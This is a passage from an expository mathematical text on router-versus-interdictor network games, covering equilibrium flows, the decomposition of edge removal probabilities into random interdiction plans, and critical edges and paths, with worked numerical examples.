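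Although the interdictor's payoff is zero, its presence affects the router, which would otherwise deliver 12 tonnes and earn 94. The interdictor's payoff counts only the goods it stops, not the 6 tonnes the smugglers no longer try to send. A security agency that also valued deterring those shipments would be playing a different game.

### Each side's costs shape the other's behaviour

Suppose p1 doubles to 20, so that every delivered tonne is worth twice as much to the router. The router still sends the same 6 tonnes along the same paths, because the break-even flows don't depend on p1. But the probability needed to keep each path unprofitable rises from 0.8 to 0.9 for a path that costs 2, and from 0.7 to 0.85 for the detour.

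Doubling p2 instead makes each stopped tonne worth more to the interdictor, so the break-even flows halve and the router sends half as much on every path except s–4–t. The removal probabilities do not change.

| | p1 = 10, p2 = 1 | p1 = 20, p2 = 1 | p1 = 10, p2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow sent | 6 | 6 | 3.5 |
| ρ on s→1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| ρ on 1→t | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| ρ on s→3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
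| Interdicted flow | 3.8 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Effective flow | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Router's payoff | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Interdictor's payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When p1 doubles, deliveries fall from 2.2 tonnes to 1.6 because the interdictor removes s→1 and s→3 more often. It removes 1→t less often, because that removal only has to cancel the 1 per tonne that the direct path saves over the detour, and this saving matters less when a tonne is worth 20. The router still earns more than before, but only because its safe tonne on s–4–t now brings in 20 − 2 = 18.

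As in the ticket game, each player's behaviour has to make the opponent indifferent. The interdictor is indifferent about removing s→3 only if the router sends exactly d/p2 over it, an amount that depends only on the interdictor's cost and reward. The router is indifferent about using s–3–t only if the interdictor blocks it with probability 1 − b_λ/p1, which depends only on the router's cost and reward.

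This separation holds only while the same limits bind. If p1 fell below 3, the detour would cost more than a delivered tonne is worth, and the router would stop using it. If p2 rose above 5, the break-even flow on s→4 would drop below its capacity of 1 tonne, and the router would lose its one safe path.

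## How are separate edge probabilities combined into one random plan?

The circulation problem gives the interdictor a removal probability for each edge, but an interdiction plan assigns a probability to each set of edges. In the example, the interdictor must remove s→1 with probability 0.7, 1→t with probability 0.1 and s→3 with probability 0.8. The interdictor must also block each path with at least its required probability π, which is 0.8 for s–1–t and s–3–t, 0.7 for the detour and 0 for s–4–t. Many plans have these edge probabilities, but some don't block the paths often enough.

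### Why the removals need coordination

Deciding about each edge separately does not produce an equilibrium here. Goods on s–1–t get through if both edges survive, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The interdictor therefore blocks this path with probability 0.73 instead of 0.8, and the router earns 10 × 0.27 − 2 = 0.7 on each tonne it sends. The router would respond by increasing the flow from 1 tonne to 4, the capacity of 1→t. Removing 1→t alone would then stop 4 tonnes at a cost of 1, so the interdictor would change its plan too.

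The missing 0.07 is the chance that the interdictor removes both edges at once (0.7 × 0.1), which wastes one of the two removals.

Separate decisions can waste more removals on longer paths. If a path has ten edges and the interdictor removes each independently with probability 0.1, it removes one edge on average but blocks the path only 65% of the time. Matuschke proves that if the edge probabilities on a path add up to at least π, separate decisions block the path with probability at least (1 − 1/e) × π, or about 63% of the requirement.

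At the other extreme, the interdictor could avoid wasted removals by removing at most one edge at a time. This works only if the probabilities of all edges in the network add up to 1 or less. Here they add up to 1.6, so the interdictor must sometimes remove two edges at once, and these should not lie on the same path. It can remove s→3 together with either s→1 or 1→t, but it must never remove s→1 and 1→t together.

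### The general problem

The interdictor removes exactly the set S of edges with probability σ_S. Dahan and colleagues ask whether nonnegative numbers σ_S exist that add up to 1 and meet the edge and path conditions from the previous section. Each set of edges has its own unknown, so listing all the unknowns is again impractical on a large network.

It helps to restate the path condition in terms of waste. If the interdictor removes k edges of a path, k − 1 of those removals are surplus. The average number of edges it removes from a path is the sum of their ρ, whatever the plan. The chance of blocking the path is this sum minus the average surplus. The plan therefore blocks the path often enough if the average surplus is no more than

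δ = (sum of ρ along the path) − π.

This difference is the path's slack. All four paths in the example have zero slack, so a valid plan can't waste any removals. With separate decisions, the average surplus on s–1–t was 0.07.

### Ordering the edges

To find sets that waste nothing, Dahan and colleagues use the order in which paths cross the edges. A partially ordered set, or poset, is a set in which some elements come before others and other pairs have no order. Two different elements can't each come before the other, and if u comes before v and v before w, then u comes before w.

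In a network without cycles, let edge u come before edge v if some path from s to t crosses u and later v. No other path can cross v before u, because the two paths together would contain a cycle. If u comes before v and v comes before w, then u comes before w, because a router can follow one path through u to v and then switch to another that leads from v to w. In the example, s→1 comes before 1→t, 1→2 and 2→t, but s→1 and s→3 have no order because no path contains both.

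A chain is a set in which every two elements are ordered. The edges s→1 and 2→t form a chain, but it isn't maximal, because 1→2 fits between them. Dahan and colleagues prove that the maximal chains are exactly the paths from s to t. An antichain is a set in which no two elements are ordered, so it can't contain two edges of the same path. An interdictor who removes an antichain therefore never removes an edge from a path that another removal has already cut.

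An element is minimal if nothing comes before it. In the example, the minimal edges are the three that leave s. The minimal elements of a poset form an antichain, and every maximal chain contains one of them.

### When a plan exists

In any valid plan, the edge probabilities along each path must add up to at least π. Solutions of the dual always satisfy this sum condition because it is one of the dual's constraints.

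The sum condition alone doesn't guarantee a plan. Dahan and colleagues add a conservation law for paths that cross. One of their examples can be pictured as a road network in which roads 1 and 2 lead to a bridge, 3, and roads 4 and 5 lead away from it. The routes 1–3–4 and 2–3–5 cross at the bridge, and swapping the parts after it gives 1–3–5 and 2–3–4. Under the conservation law, the required probabilities of the two original routes must have the same sum as those of the two new ones. Here, each route that starts on road 1 has a required probability of 0.8 and each route that starts on road 2 has one of 0.6, so both sums are 1.4.

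The interdiction game always satisfies this law. The required probability of a path is 1 minus the sum of b/p1 + μ over its edges, and two paths that swap their endings still use the same edges in total. A requirement of this form, a constant minus an amount for each element, is called affine.

Another of their examples shows what can go wrong without the law. A network has six checkpoints at its nodes and five routes through them. The interdictor must close checkpoints 1, 4 and 5 with probability 0.4 each and never close the other three.

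| Route | Sum of ρ | Required π |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3–5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1–4–5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1–4–6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2–4–5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2–4–6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Every route satisfies the sum condition. But route 1–3–5 has no slack, so the interdictor can never close checkpoints 1 and 5 together. For the same reason, route 1–4–6 rules out closing 1 and 4 together, and route 2–4–5 rules out closing 4 and 5 together. The interdictor would therefore have to close checkpoints 1, 4 and 5 on separate occasions, which is impossible because their probabilities add up to 1.2, more than the maximum of 1.

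The requirements for routes 1–4–5 and 2–4–6 violate the conservation law. They add up to 1.2, but swapping the routes' endings at checkpoint 4 gives 1–4–6 and 2–4–5, whose requirements add up to 1.6. To satisfy the law with the other requirements unchanged, the required probability for 1–4–5 would have to be 1.2, but no probability can exceed 1.

Dahan and colleagues prove that a plan exists if the requirements satisfy the sum condition and the conservation law, each ρ lies between 0 and 1, and no π exceeds 1. They derive this from a stronger theorem about how often the interdictor must act. Among all ways of meeting the edge and path requirements, the smallest possible total probability of the non-empty sets equals the largest single value of ρ or π.

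The total can't be smaller than the largest ρ or π, because the sets that contain an edge have total probability ρ, and the sets that block a path have total probability at least π. It remains to prove that some plan achieves this minimum. Since no ρ or π exceeds 1, the minimum is at most 1, and the interdictor can assign any remaining probability to removing nothing. In the example, the largest value is 0.8, so the interdictor can remove nothing up to 20% of the time.

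### Building a plan from minimal elements

Dahan and colleagues prove the theorem with an algorithm that adds one set to the plan at a time. It keeps track of how much probability each edge still needs and how much slack each path has left. Call a path tight if its slack is zero. Each round has four steps:

1. Take the edges that still need some probability. Keep the order between two of them only if a tight path contains both.
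2. Select the minimal elements of this smaller poset.
3. Give this set as much probability as possible. The limit comes when one of its edges needs no more, or when a path that contains several of its edges runs out of slack.
4. Update the edges and the slacks. Set aside each path whose first edge from step 1 is not in the set.

The rounds continue until no edge needs any more probability.

In the running example, all the paths are tight. The edges that need probability are s→1, 1→t and s→3. Because s→1 comes before 1→t, the first set is {s→1, s→3}. It gets probability 0.7, which is all that s→1 needs. Both 1→t and s→3 still need 0.1, and no path contains both, so the second set is {1→t, s→3}, with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.2, the interdictor removes nothing.

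This plan blocks s–1–t with probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, the detour with probability 0.7 and s–3–t with probability 0.8, exactly as required.

The bridge example is more complicated because its routes start with slack. Its five elements, in order, need probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7.

| Round | Tight routes | Set | Probability | What stops the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.3 | road 2 needs no more, and 1–3–4 has no slack left |
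| 2 | 1–3–4 | 1, 5 | 0.1 | road 1 needs no more |
| 3 | 1–3–4 | 3, 5 | 0.1 | 1–3–5 has no slack left |
| 4 | 1–3–4, 1–3–5 | 3 | 0.1 | the bridge needs no more |
| 5 | 1–3–4, 1–3–5 | 4, 5 | 0.2 | roads 4 and 5 need no more |

In the first round, no route is tight, so no element comes before another and the algorithm selects all five. Removing them all takes two more elements than necessary from every route. Route 1–3–4 starts with a slack of 0.6, which allows this set a probability of 0.3. Later sets contain at most one of the route's remaining elements. The probabilities of all the selected sets again add up to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for removing nothing.

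### Why the algorithm works

No set contains two edges of a tight path, because one would come before the other and only the first could be minimal. For the other paths, step 3 stops before the surplus exceeds the slack. So every path that the algorithm still tracks stays within its limit.

The conservation law ensures that the paths the algorithm sets aside are safe too. Suppose the algorithm sets aside path P, and let x be the first edge of P that still needed probability at the start of the round. Since x isn't minimal, some tight path Q crosses an edge y of the selected set before reaching x. Let R be the path that follows Q as far as x and then continues along P. R contains y and every edge of P that still needed probability. The other combination, R′, follows P as far as x and then continues along Q.

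P and Q use the same edges between them as R and R′, so the two pairs have the same total ρ. By the conservation law, they also have the same total π. Therefore

slack of P + slack of Q = slack of R + slack of R′.

Q has zero slack and R′ has nonnegative slack, so P has at least as much slack as R. From this round on, every set contains at least as many edges of R as of P, so P can't exceed its limit unless R does. If the algorithm sets R aside later, the same argument gives another path to replace it.

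The equation also shows that if P and Q are both tight, then so are R and R′. The order in step 1 is therefore a valid partial order, because if one tight path leads from u to v and another from v to w, their combination is a tight path from u to w.

The total probability of the sets is as small as possible because it equals the largest starting value of ρ or π. In the running example, this maximum starts at 0.8, falls to 0.1 after the first round and reaches 0 after the second. Each round lowers it by exactly the probability of the new set, so these probabilities add up to its starting value. The new set blocks every path that the algorithm still tracks, so the requirements of those paths fall by this amount, as do the needs of the edges in the set. An edge outside the set shares a tight path with an edge in it, and that path's requirement is at least the sum of the two edges' needs, so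 the outside edge can't keep the maximum from falling.

*Decomposing Probability Marginals Beyond Affine Requirements* (Matuschke, 2023) shows that the algorithm doesn't have to use minimal elements, so it can be extended to some systems other than paths. The set it chooses must still contain at most one edge of each tight path, but it can miss any path that another path dominates. In the running example, s–1–t dominates the detour. The only edge of s–1–t that the detour avoids is 1→t, which the interdictor removes with probability 0.1. If the plan blocks s–1–t with probability 0.8, it must block the detour with probability at least 0.7, as the detour requires. This more general algorithm needs at most |E|(|E| + 1)/2 rounds for |E| edges, if a suitable set exists in each round.

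### Avoiding the list of paths

The basic algorithm has to store the slack of every path, which is impractical for the twenty-stage chain, with its million paths. Dahan and colleagues give a faster version that works when the requirements are affine, as they are in the interdiction game.

If each edge has length b/p1 + ρ + μ, the slack of a path is its length minus 1. Two edges therefore share a tight path exactly when the shortest path through both has length 1. A standard shortest-path calculation can check this for every pair of edges without listing the paths. The faster version finds how much probability a set can have by computing the shortest path through exactly two of the set's edges, then exactly three, and so on, updating the lengths and the target of 1 after each round.

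On a network with |V| nodes and |E| edges, this version finds a plan in O(|V|²|E|³) time. The plan contains at most |E| + |E|(|V| − 2)/2 + 1 sets, including the empty set.

When every path is tight from the start, as in the running example, the problem is a version of graph colouring in which each edge needs a certain amount of colour and two edges on the same path can't share any. Dahan and colleagues note that their algorithm then reduces to one that Hoàng published in 1994, whose running time grows only with the square of the number of elements.

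### A plan from one random number

Matuschke found a simpler method. Each edge gets an interval between 0 and 1 whose length is the edge's ρ. The interdictor draws one number τ uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and removes every edge whose interval contains τ. Each edge is then removed with probability ρ, wherever its interval lies. The positions matter only for the paths, because if the intervals of edges on the same path overlap too much, the interdictor wastes removals by taking out several edges when one would block the path.

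Matuschke positions the intervals using the same edge lengths, b/p1 + ρ + μ. Each edge's interval begins at the shortest distance from s to the edge's start node. If the interval would extend beyond 1, Matuschke shifts it back so that it ends at 1. This shift is never needed with an optimal dual solution, because every edge with a positive ρ then lies on a path of length exactly 1.

In the example, the distance to node 1 is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. The edges with a positive ρ get these intervals:

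| Edge | Distance to its first node | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| s→1 | 0 | 0 to 0.7 |
| s→3 | 0 | 0 to 0.8 |
| 1→t | 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.9 |

If τ is below 0.7, the interdictor removes s→1 and s→3. It removes only s→3 if τ is between 0.7 and 0.8, only 1→t if τ is between 0.8 and 0.9, and nothing if τ is above 0.9.

### Why the intervals block each path often enough

Matuschke's proof covers a wider class of systems, but a short argument is enough for an ordinary network. Let D be a node's potential from the previous section, which is its shortest distance from s, capped at 1. Along any path from s to t, D starts at 0 and ends at 1, and it rises on each edge by at most that edge's length.

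Each edge of the path gets a stretch of the line that starts at the value of D at the edge's first node and is as long as the edge. These stretches cover the line from 0 to 1. For any τ below 1, there is a last node on the path where D is at most τ. D is above τ at the next node, so the stretch of the edge between these two nodes contains τ.

The first part of each stretch, of length ρ, is the edge's removal interval. The rest has length b/p1 + μ and is a gap. If τ falls outside all the removal intervals of the path, it must fall in one of these gaps. Their total length is at most the sum of b/p1 + μ along the path, so the interdictor misses the path with at most this probability. It therefore blocks the path with probability at least

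1 − Σ (b/p1 + μ) = π.

An interval shifted back to end at 1 still covers every point on the line that it covered before, so the argument also holds for it.

On s–1–t, the gaps run from 0.7 to 0.8 and from 0.9 to 1. Their total length, 0.2, equals the transport cost of 2 divided by p1. The detour's gaps total 0.3, and the whole line is a gap for s–4–t.

### Different plans with the same probabilities

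The two methods give different plans, and there are many others. The third plan in this table removes at least one edge every time.

| Set removed | Minimal elements | Intervals | Always removes something |
|---|---|---|---|
| s→1 and s→3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1→t and s→3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| s→1 only | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| s→3 only | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1→t only | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| nothing | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

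All three have the same edge probabilities and block every path equally often, so each one forms an equilibrium with the router's optimal flow.

The interdictor only has to coordinate s→1 with 1→t. It could decide about s→3 separately, because no path contains both s→3 and either of the other two edges. A security agency could therefore let the inspectors at s→3 make their own random decisions, as long as the inspectors at s→1 and 1→t never go out on the same day.

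The interval method also makes such coordination easy on a large network. Headquarters can send every team the same random number each day, and each team needs to know only its own interval, so nobody has to list the sets in the plan.

### What the two methods cost

Both methods start from an optimal solution of the circulation problem and its dual. The interval method then needs only the shortest distances from s. A single run of Dijkstra's algorithm finds them by visiting the nodes in order of their distance from s and looking at each edge once. In the example, the distances to nodes 1 to 4 equal the potentials in the previous section, so an interdictor who has already computed these potentials doesn't need the extra run.

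To write out the plan as a list of sets, the interdictor sorts the endpoints of the edges' intervals. Each interval has two endpoints, so the endpoints divide the line into at most 2|E| + 1 pieces. The set of removed edges is the same throughout each piece, so the plan has at most 2|E| + 1 sets.

The chain of twenty stages has 41 nodes and 60 edges, so |V|²|E|³ is about 360 million. The bound on the number of sets is 1,231, or 121 with intervals. These are upper limits, and the algorithm of Dahan and colleagues may finish much sooner, as it did after two rounds in the example. It also guarantees the highest possible probability of removing nothing, which the interval method doesn't. In the example, that probability is 0.2 with their algorithm and 0.1 with intervals.

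The interval method works only for affine requirements, while the existence theorem covers any that satisfy the conservation law. Matuschke shows that this difference is smaller than it seems, but some requirements do satisfy the law without being affine. Suppose elements a and a′ both come before z and z′, giving four two-element chains. Let the required probability be 0 for the chain a–z and 1 for the other three. The conservation law holds because swapping at a shared element only turns the two chains into each other. But no amounts attached to the four elements can produce these requirements. With the constant set to 1, the three chains that require 1 force all four amounts to be zero, and then a–z would require 1 as well.

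The solution is to also attach amounts to the links between consecutive elements. An amount of 1 on the link from a to z, and 0 everywhere else, gives the right requirements. Matuschke proves that such amounts exist for every poset that satisfies the conservation law, and that a computer can find them efficiently. The interdictor can then treat both elements and links as parts of a larger network and place the intervals as before. The links have a removal probability of zero, so they never appear in the plan.

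## Do these solutions describe every equilibrium?

Any optimal flow and any interdiction plan built from an optimal dual solution form an equilibrium. Dahan and colleagues also prove the harder converse, that in every equilibrium the router's average flow is optimal and the interdictor's edge and path probabilities match an optimal dual solution. The proof uses a separate argument for each player.

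### Why the router stays within break-even on average

Suppose the router's average flow f′ and some plan P′ form an equilibrium, whether or not either comes from the circulation problem. The minimal-element algorithm builds a plan P from an optimal dual solution, and P forms an equilibrium with the optimal flow. Since equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, P also forms an equilibrium with f′.

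P is useful because it sometimes removes nothing, with probability 0.2 in the running example. P has a positive probability of removing nothing in any network where every path has a positive cost, because every ρ and π is then below 1.

A player who randomises in equilibrium must do equally well with every choice that has positive probability, and no other choice can do better. Removing nothing is therefore a best response to f′. It earns zero, so removing a single edge can't earn more than zero:

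p2 × (flow on the edge) − d ≤ 0.

So f′ puts at most d/p2 on every edge, which means that it satisfies all the limits of the circulation problem.

The flow f′ is also optimal for the circulation problem. All equilibria have the same average v1, which is the problem's optimal value, z*. Since removing nothing is a best response to f′, v1 must equal z* when the router sends f′ and the interdictor removes nothing. In that case, v1 is S − T/p1, the quantity that the circulation problem maximises.

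In the running example, suppose the router sends a third tonne along s–3–t. An interdictor who follows the minimal-element plan removes nothing one day in five. On those days it could remove s→3, stopping 3 tonnes at a cost of 2. The plan is therefore not a best response to this flow, so the flow can't be part of any equilibrium, even one where the interdictor uses a different plan.

The argument needs the empty set because removing an edge can stop less flow when other edges are also removed than it would alone. For example, if the interdictor has already removed s→1, also removing 1→t stops no additional flow, however much the router sends over 1→t.

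The limit applies only to the average. The router could send 5 tonnes along s–3–t two days in five and nothing on the other days, since this averages 2 tonnes a day and the interdictor can't tell which kind of day it is. But on the safe path s–4–t, the router must average 1 tonne a day and the edge s→4 can't carry more than 1, so the router sends exactly 1 tonne every day.

### Why the interdictor's probabilities solve the dual

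For the interdictor, take any equilibrium plan P′. Let ρ′ be its edge probabilities and h_λ the chance that it blocks path λ. In the zero-sum version of the game, the router gets a bonus worth the removal cost, and each tonne on λ adds 1 − b_λ/p1 − h_λ on average. The router's best result against P′ is z*, so

z* = Σ ρ′ × d/p2 + the maximum of Σ (1 − b_λ/p1 − h_λ) × f_λ,

where the maximum is over all flows that respect the capacities. The proof now rewrites the right-hand side in three steps:

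1. By strong duality, the maximum equals the lowest possible Σ μc, where the capacity prices μ along each path must add up to at least 1 − b_λ/p1 − h_λ.
2. Replace h_λ by the sum of ρ′ along the path. This sum is at least h_λ, so the prices have less to cover and the total can't rise.
3. Choose the edge probabilities freely as well, instead of keeping them at ρ′. Again, the total can't rise.

Step 3 produces the dual of the circulation problem, whose minimum is z*. The total began at z*, never rose and ended at z*, so it never changed.

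Let μ′ minimize the objective in step 1. It also satisfies the weaker constraints in step 2, and together ρ′ and μ′ give the dual objective the value z*, so they are an optimal dual solution. This proves the edge condition. The path condition follows from the constraints in step 1, which rearrange to h_λ ≥ 1 − b_λ/p1 − Σ μ′ = π_λ.

In the running example, the steps show what is wrong with plans that don't form an equilibrium:

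| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal elements | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Same ρ, but separate decisions | 4.88 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Coordinated, with ρ = 0.9 on s→3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Coordinated, with ρ = 0.7 on s→3 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

With separate decisions, the extra 0.28 arises because the router can make a profit of 0.07 per tonne, in units of p1, on 4 tonnes sent along s–1–t. The other two plans waste nothing but have the wrong edge probabilities. Removing s→3 with probability 0.9 costs the interdictor 0.2 more than necessary. Removing it with probability 0.7 saves the interdictor 0.2, but the router can then gain 0.1 per tonne on 5 tonnes sent along s–3–t.

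### What can differ between equilibria

In the running example, the circulation problem and its dual each have only one optimal solution, so every equilibrium has the same average flow and the same edge probabilities. The interdictor can vary only how it combines the removals. Once it chooses how often to remove s→3 together with s→1 and how often together with 1→t, the edge probabilities determine the rest of the plan.

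The minimal-element plan always pairs 1→t with s→3, while the interval plan never does. If the router sends its usual 6 tonnes, these are the chances of each delivery:

| Tonnes that arrive | Minimal elements | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both plans let an average of 2.2 tonnes through. The payoffs in this game depend only on averages, so the players are indifferent between the plans, although a smuggler who needed a complete delivery would prefer the minimal-element plan.

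Other networks leave more open. In the six-edge network with a hub m, suppose that p1 is 10, p2 is 1, transport costs 1 per tonne on every edge and each edge costs 0.5 to remove. The optimal flow then puts half a tonne on every edge. The interdictor can guard mainly the roads before the hub, mainly the roads after it, or both equally:

| Edge | ρ, mainly before | ρ, equally | ρ, mainly after |
|---|---|---|---|
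| s→m | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| s→a | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| m→t | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| b→t | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each column is an optimal dual solution, and in each the interdictor spends an average of 0.7.

The router also has a choice here, because this edge flow can be split into paths in more than one way. Removing s→a and b→t together would stop more goods under some splits than under others, but no equilibrium plan removes both edges. They both lie on the path s–a–m–b–t, which carries goods in some equilibrium. Because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, an equilibrium plan never wastes a removal by cutting such a path twice. The router can therefore split an optimal edge flow into paths in any way.

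Dahan and colleagues contrast this with the robust maximum flow problem, where the router maximizes the flow that survives the worst removal of a limited number of edges. Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Stiller showed that the split can matter in that problem.

Even the total flow can vary between equilibria, although only by coincidence. Suppose the running example also had a direct road from s to t with a transport cost of 10, a capacity of 5 and a removal cost of 2. Each tonne would earn exactly its transport cost, so the router could send any average amount from 0 to 2 tonnes along the road in equilibrium. Its total flow would then lie between 6 and 8 tonnes, but its payoff would always be 8.

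In other networks the router's payoff varies between equilibria, as it did in the single-edge network where c, b and d were all 1. Since v1 is the same in every equilibrium, the router earns less in one than in another only if the interdictor spends more on removals.

### Why transport must cost something

The router's half of the proof fails if a path is free to use. Take a single edge with b = 0, c = 5, d = 2, p1 = 10 and p2 = 1. Suppose the interdictor always removes the edge and the router always sends 5 tonnes. The router earns nothing, and would still earn nothing if it sent less. The interdictor earns 3 by stopping 5 tonnes at a cost of 2, and would earn nothing if it left the edge alone. This is therefore an equilibrium, even though the break-even flow is only 2 tonnes.

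Any flow from 2 to 5 tonnes gives an equilibrium, so the interdictor's payoff can be anything from 0 to 3. The proof fails because the only optimal ρ is now 1. In equilibrium, the interdictor always removes something, so the router can exceed the break-even flow without giving the interdictor a reason to change its plan.

Now suppose transport costs 1 per tonne. If the router sent more than 2 tonnes on average, the interdictor would always remove the edge, and the router would lose 1 on every tonne. If it sent less than 2, the interdictor would never remove the edge, and the router would want to send 5. So the average flow must be 2 tonnes. The interdictor earns nothing and removes the edge with probability 0.9, which makes the router indifferent to how much it sends.

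Even at a much smaller cost of 0.01 per tonne, the router still sends exactly 2 tonnes on average, and the interdictor removes the edge with probability 0.999. So of all the equilibria with free transport, only the one with a flow of 2 tonnes resembles the outcome when transport is almost free.

The interdictor's half of the proof doesn't use transport costs. Dahan and colleagues note that when paths have no transport cost, the edge and path conditions still describe all of the interdictor's equilibrium plans. An optimal flow is still an equilibrium strategy for the router, but other kinds of equilibrium strategy also exist.

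### When the interdictor doesn't randomise

In a pure equilibrium, neither player randomises. The router never needs to, and the interdictor must choose a single set of edges, so it removes each edge with probability 0 or 1. When transport has a cost, no optimal ρ reaches 1, so this set must be empty. A pure equilibrium then exists exactly when some optimal dual solution has ρ = 0 on every edge.

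One can check this by solving the router's problem with only the capacity limits, as if there were no interdictor. If the optimal value is still z*, the capacity prices from that problem, with every ρ set to zero, are an optimal solution of the full dual. If the value is higher, the break-even limits reduce what the router can achieve, and every optimal dual solution has at least one nonzero ρ.

In the running example, the router would earn 94 without an interdictor, so the value is 9.4 instead of 4.6, and there is no pure equilibrium. A pure equilibrium would exist if removing edges s→1, 1→t and s→3 cost at least 6, 4 and 5 respectively, the amounts they carry when the router sends all 12 tonnes. The router would then send all 12 tonnes, and the interdictor would have no reason to remove any edge.

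Changing the value of the goods can have the same effect. If p2 is 0.25 or less, a stopped tonne is worth so little to the interdictor that even removing 1→t, which stops 4 tonnes at a cost of 1, brings no net gain. If p1 is 2 or less, no path earns the router a profit, so it can send nothing, which leaves nothing to interdict.

A game can have both pure and mixed equilibria, as the single-edge network where c, b and d are all 1 does.

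### Matuschke's extension and conjecture

Matuschke proves that if every edge has a positive transport cost, the circulation problem and its dual also describe every equilibrium in a wider class of systems, which includes networks with cycles. As before, the proof requires an equilibrium plan that sometimes removes nothing.

Matuschke obtains one by combining two random choices. The interdictor draws a random cut in which each edge appears with probability b/p1 + ρ + μ, leaving aside any surplus on edges that it never removes. It also draws a random number between 0 and 1, and it removes an edge of the cut only if the number is below

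ρ / (b/p1 + ρ + μ).

If b is positive on every edge, all these ratios are below 1. When the random number is high enough, no edge can be chosen, so the interdictor removes nothing. In the running example, the largest ratio is 0.8/0.9, for s→3, so the interdictor removes nothing with probability at least 1/9.

Matuschke conjectures that it is enough for each path to have a positive total cost, even if some of its edges are free. The proof by Dahan and colleagues already works under this weaker condition for acyclic networks, because it requires only that ρ and π stay below 1. The question is open for the wider class.

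A small network shows why Matuschke's construction doesn't settle the conjecture. Suppose there are two separate routes, s–1–t and s–2–t. The edges s→1 and 2→t are free, the other two cost 1 per tonne, and p1 is 10. If the free edges are also the cheapest to remove, the interdictor must remove each of them with probability 0.9. Their ratios are exactly 1, so the random number never rules them out, and the random cut must miss each of them 10% of the time. If it always misses both together, the interdictor removes nothing 10% of the time, but if it never misses both together, the interdictor always removes something. The construction allows either, so proving the conjecture would require a way to choose the cuts or a different construction.

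## Which paths and edges are critical?

The circulation problem and its dual describe every equilibrium, so they also determine which paths and edges are critical. A path is critical if the router uses it with positive probability in at least one equilibrium, and an edge is critical if the interdictor removes it with positive probability in at least one. A pipeline company could use the critical edges to see where attacks might come, and a security agency could use the critical paths to see where smugglers might go. Earlier researchers looked for critical edges in minimum cuts.

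### The minimum cut as the first answer

In *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, Washburn and Wood (1995) modelled drug traffic through Latin America and the Caribbean. An evader picks one path from s to t, and an interdictor inspects one edge. If the edge lies on the path, the interdictor detects the evader with a known probability q, which can vary by edge.

They showed that network flow methods solve this game, although it has no capacities or transport costs. One way is to give each edge an artificial capacity of 1/q, where q is the probability that inspecting the edge detects an evader who crosses it. Edges where inspections often fail can then carry more flow. Let F be the maximum flow. The evader picks each path with probability equal to its share of this flow, and so crosses any given edge with probability at most 1/(qF). Inspecting that edge therefore detects the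 evader with probability at most 1/F. The interdictor takes a minimum cut and inspects each of its edges with probability 1/(qF). These probabilities add up to 1 because the cut has capacity F. Every path crosses the cut, so the interdictor detects the evader with probability at least 1/F on any path.

Suppose three roads lead into a town and two exit roads lead from it to the destination. Inspections always succeed, except on the second exit, where they succeed two times in three. The exits have capacities of 1 and 1.5, and each entrance has a capacity of 1, so the exits form the minimum cut and F is 2.5. The interdictor inspects the first exit with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6, and detects the evader 40% of the time. It inspects the second exit more often because inspections are less likely to succeed there. It never inspects an entrance, because an evader who uses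 all three equally would be caught there only a third of the time.

If inspections always succeed, every capacity is 1. Calinescu, Kapoor and colleagues (2012) describe the equilibrium for this case in *Adversary Games in Secure/Reliable Network Routing*. The interdictor inspects every edge of a minimum cut equally often, and the evader chooses with equal probability among as many edge-disjoint paths as the cut has edges. They also study a router that needs a path for each of several source-destination pairs. A single cut is then not enough to determine the interdictor's probabilities, which come from a linear program for several flows at once.

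Later models were closer to the present game. According to Dahan and colleagues, Gueye and Marbukh (2012) replaced the single path with a whole flow and added a cost for the interdictor's attack, but still let the interdictor remove only one edge. Dahan and Amin then added transport costs and let the interdictor remove any set of edges.

In the simple case described earlier, where removal costs equal capacities and the cheapest paths can carry a maximum flow, the interdictor can always use a minimum cut. In 2015, Dahan and Amin also proved that in every equilibrium where removal is worthwhile, the interdictor never removes a set that costs more than a minimum cut, and it removes only edges that every cheapest maximum flow fills. In one of their networks, the cheapest maximum flow fills three of the nine edges, so the interdictor has 8 sets to consider instead of 512.

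But an edge can be critical without belonging to a minimum cut, even in this simple case. In a 2016 example from Dahan and Amin, the only minimum cut consists of the edges 2→t and 3→t, and the cheapest paths cost 3. If p1 is between 3 and 4, there is an equilibrium in which the interdictor removes s→2 and s→3 instead. These two edges aren't a cut, because another route avoids them. That route costs at least 4 per tonne, so the router would lose money on it even without interdiction.

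### When a cut is enough

If all paths cost the same amount α, with α below p1, the circulation problem reduces to a maximum flow problem with edge limits min(c, d/p2). Every optimal dual solution is a weighted average of minimum cuts for these limits, multiplied by 1 − α/p1. An edge is critical exactly when it belongs to at least one of these minimum cuts and its break-even flow is at most its capacity.

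These cuts need not have the lowest capacity. In 2016, Dahan and Amin conjectured that when removal costs differ from capacities, the cut with the lowest removal cost might replace the minimum cut. If all paths have the same cost, the conjecture holds when every edge's break-even flow is below its capacity. If some edge fails this condition, the cut with the lowest removal cost can contain an edge that carries too little flow to be worth removing.

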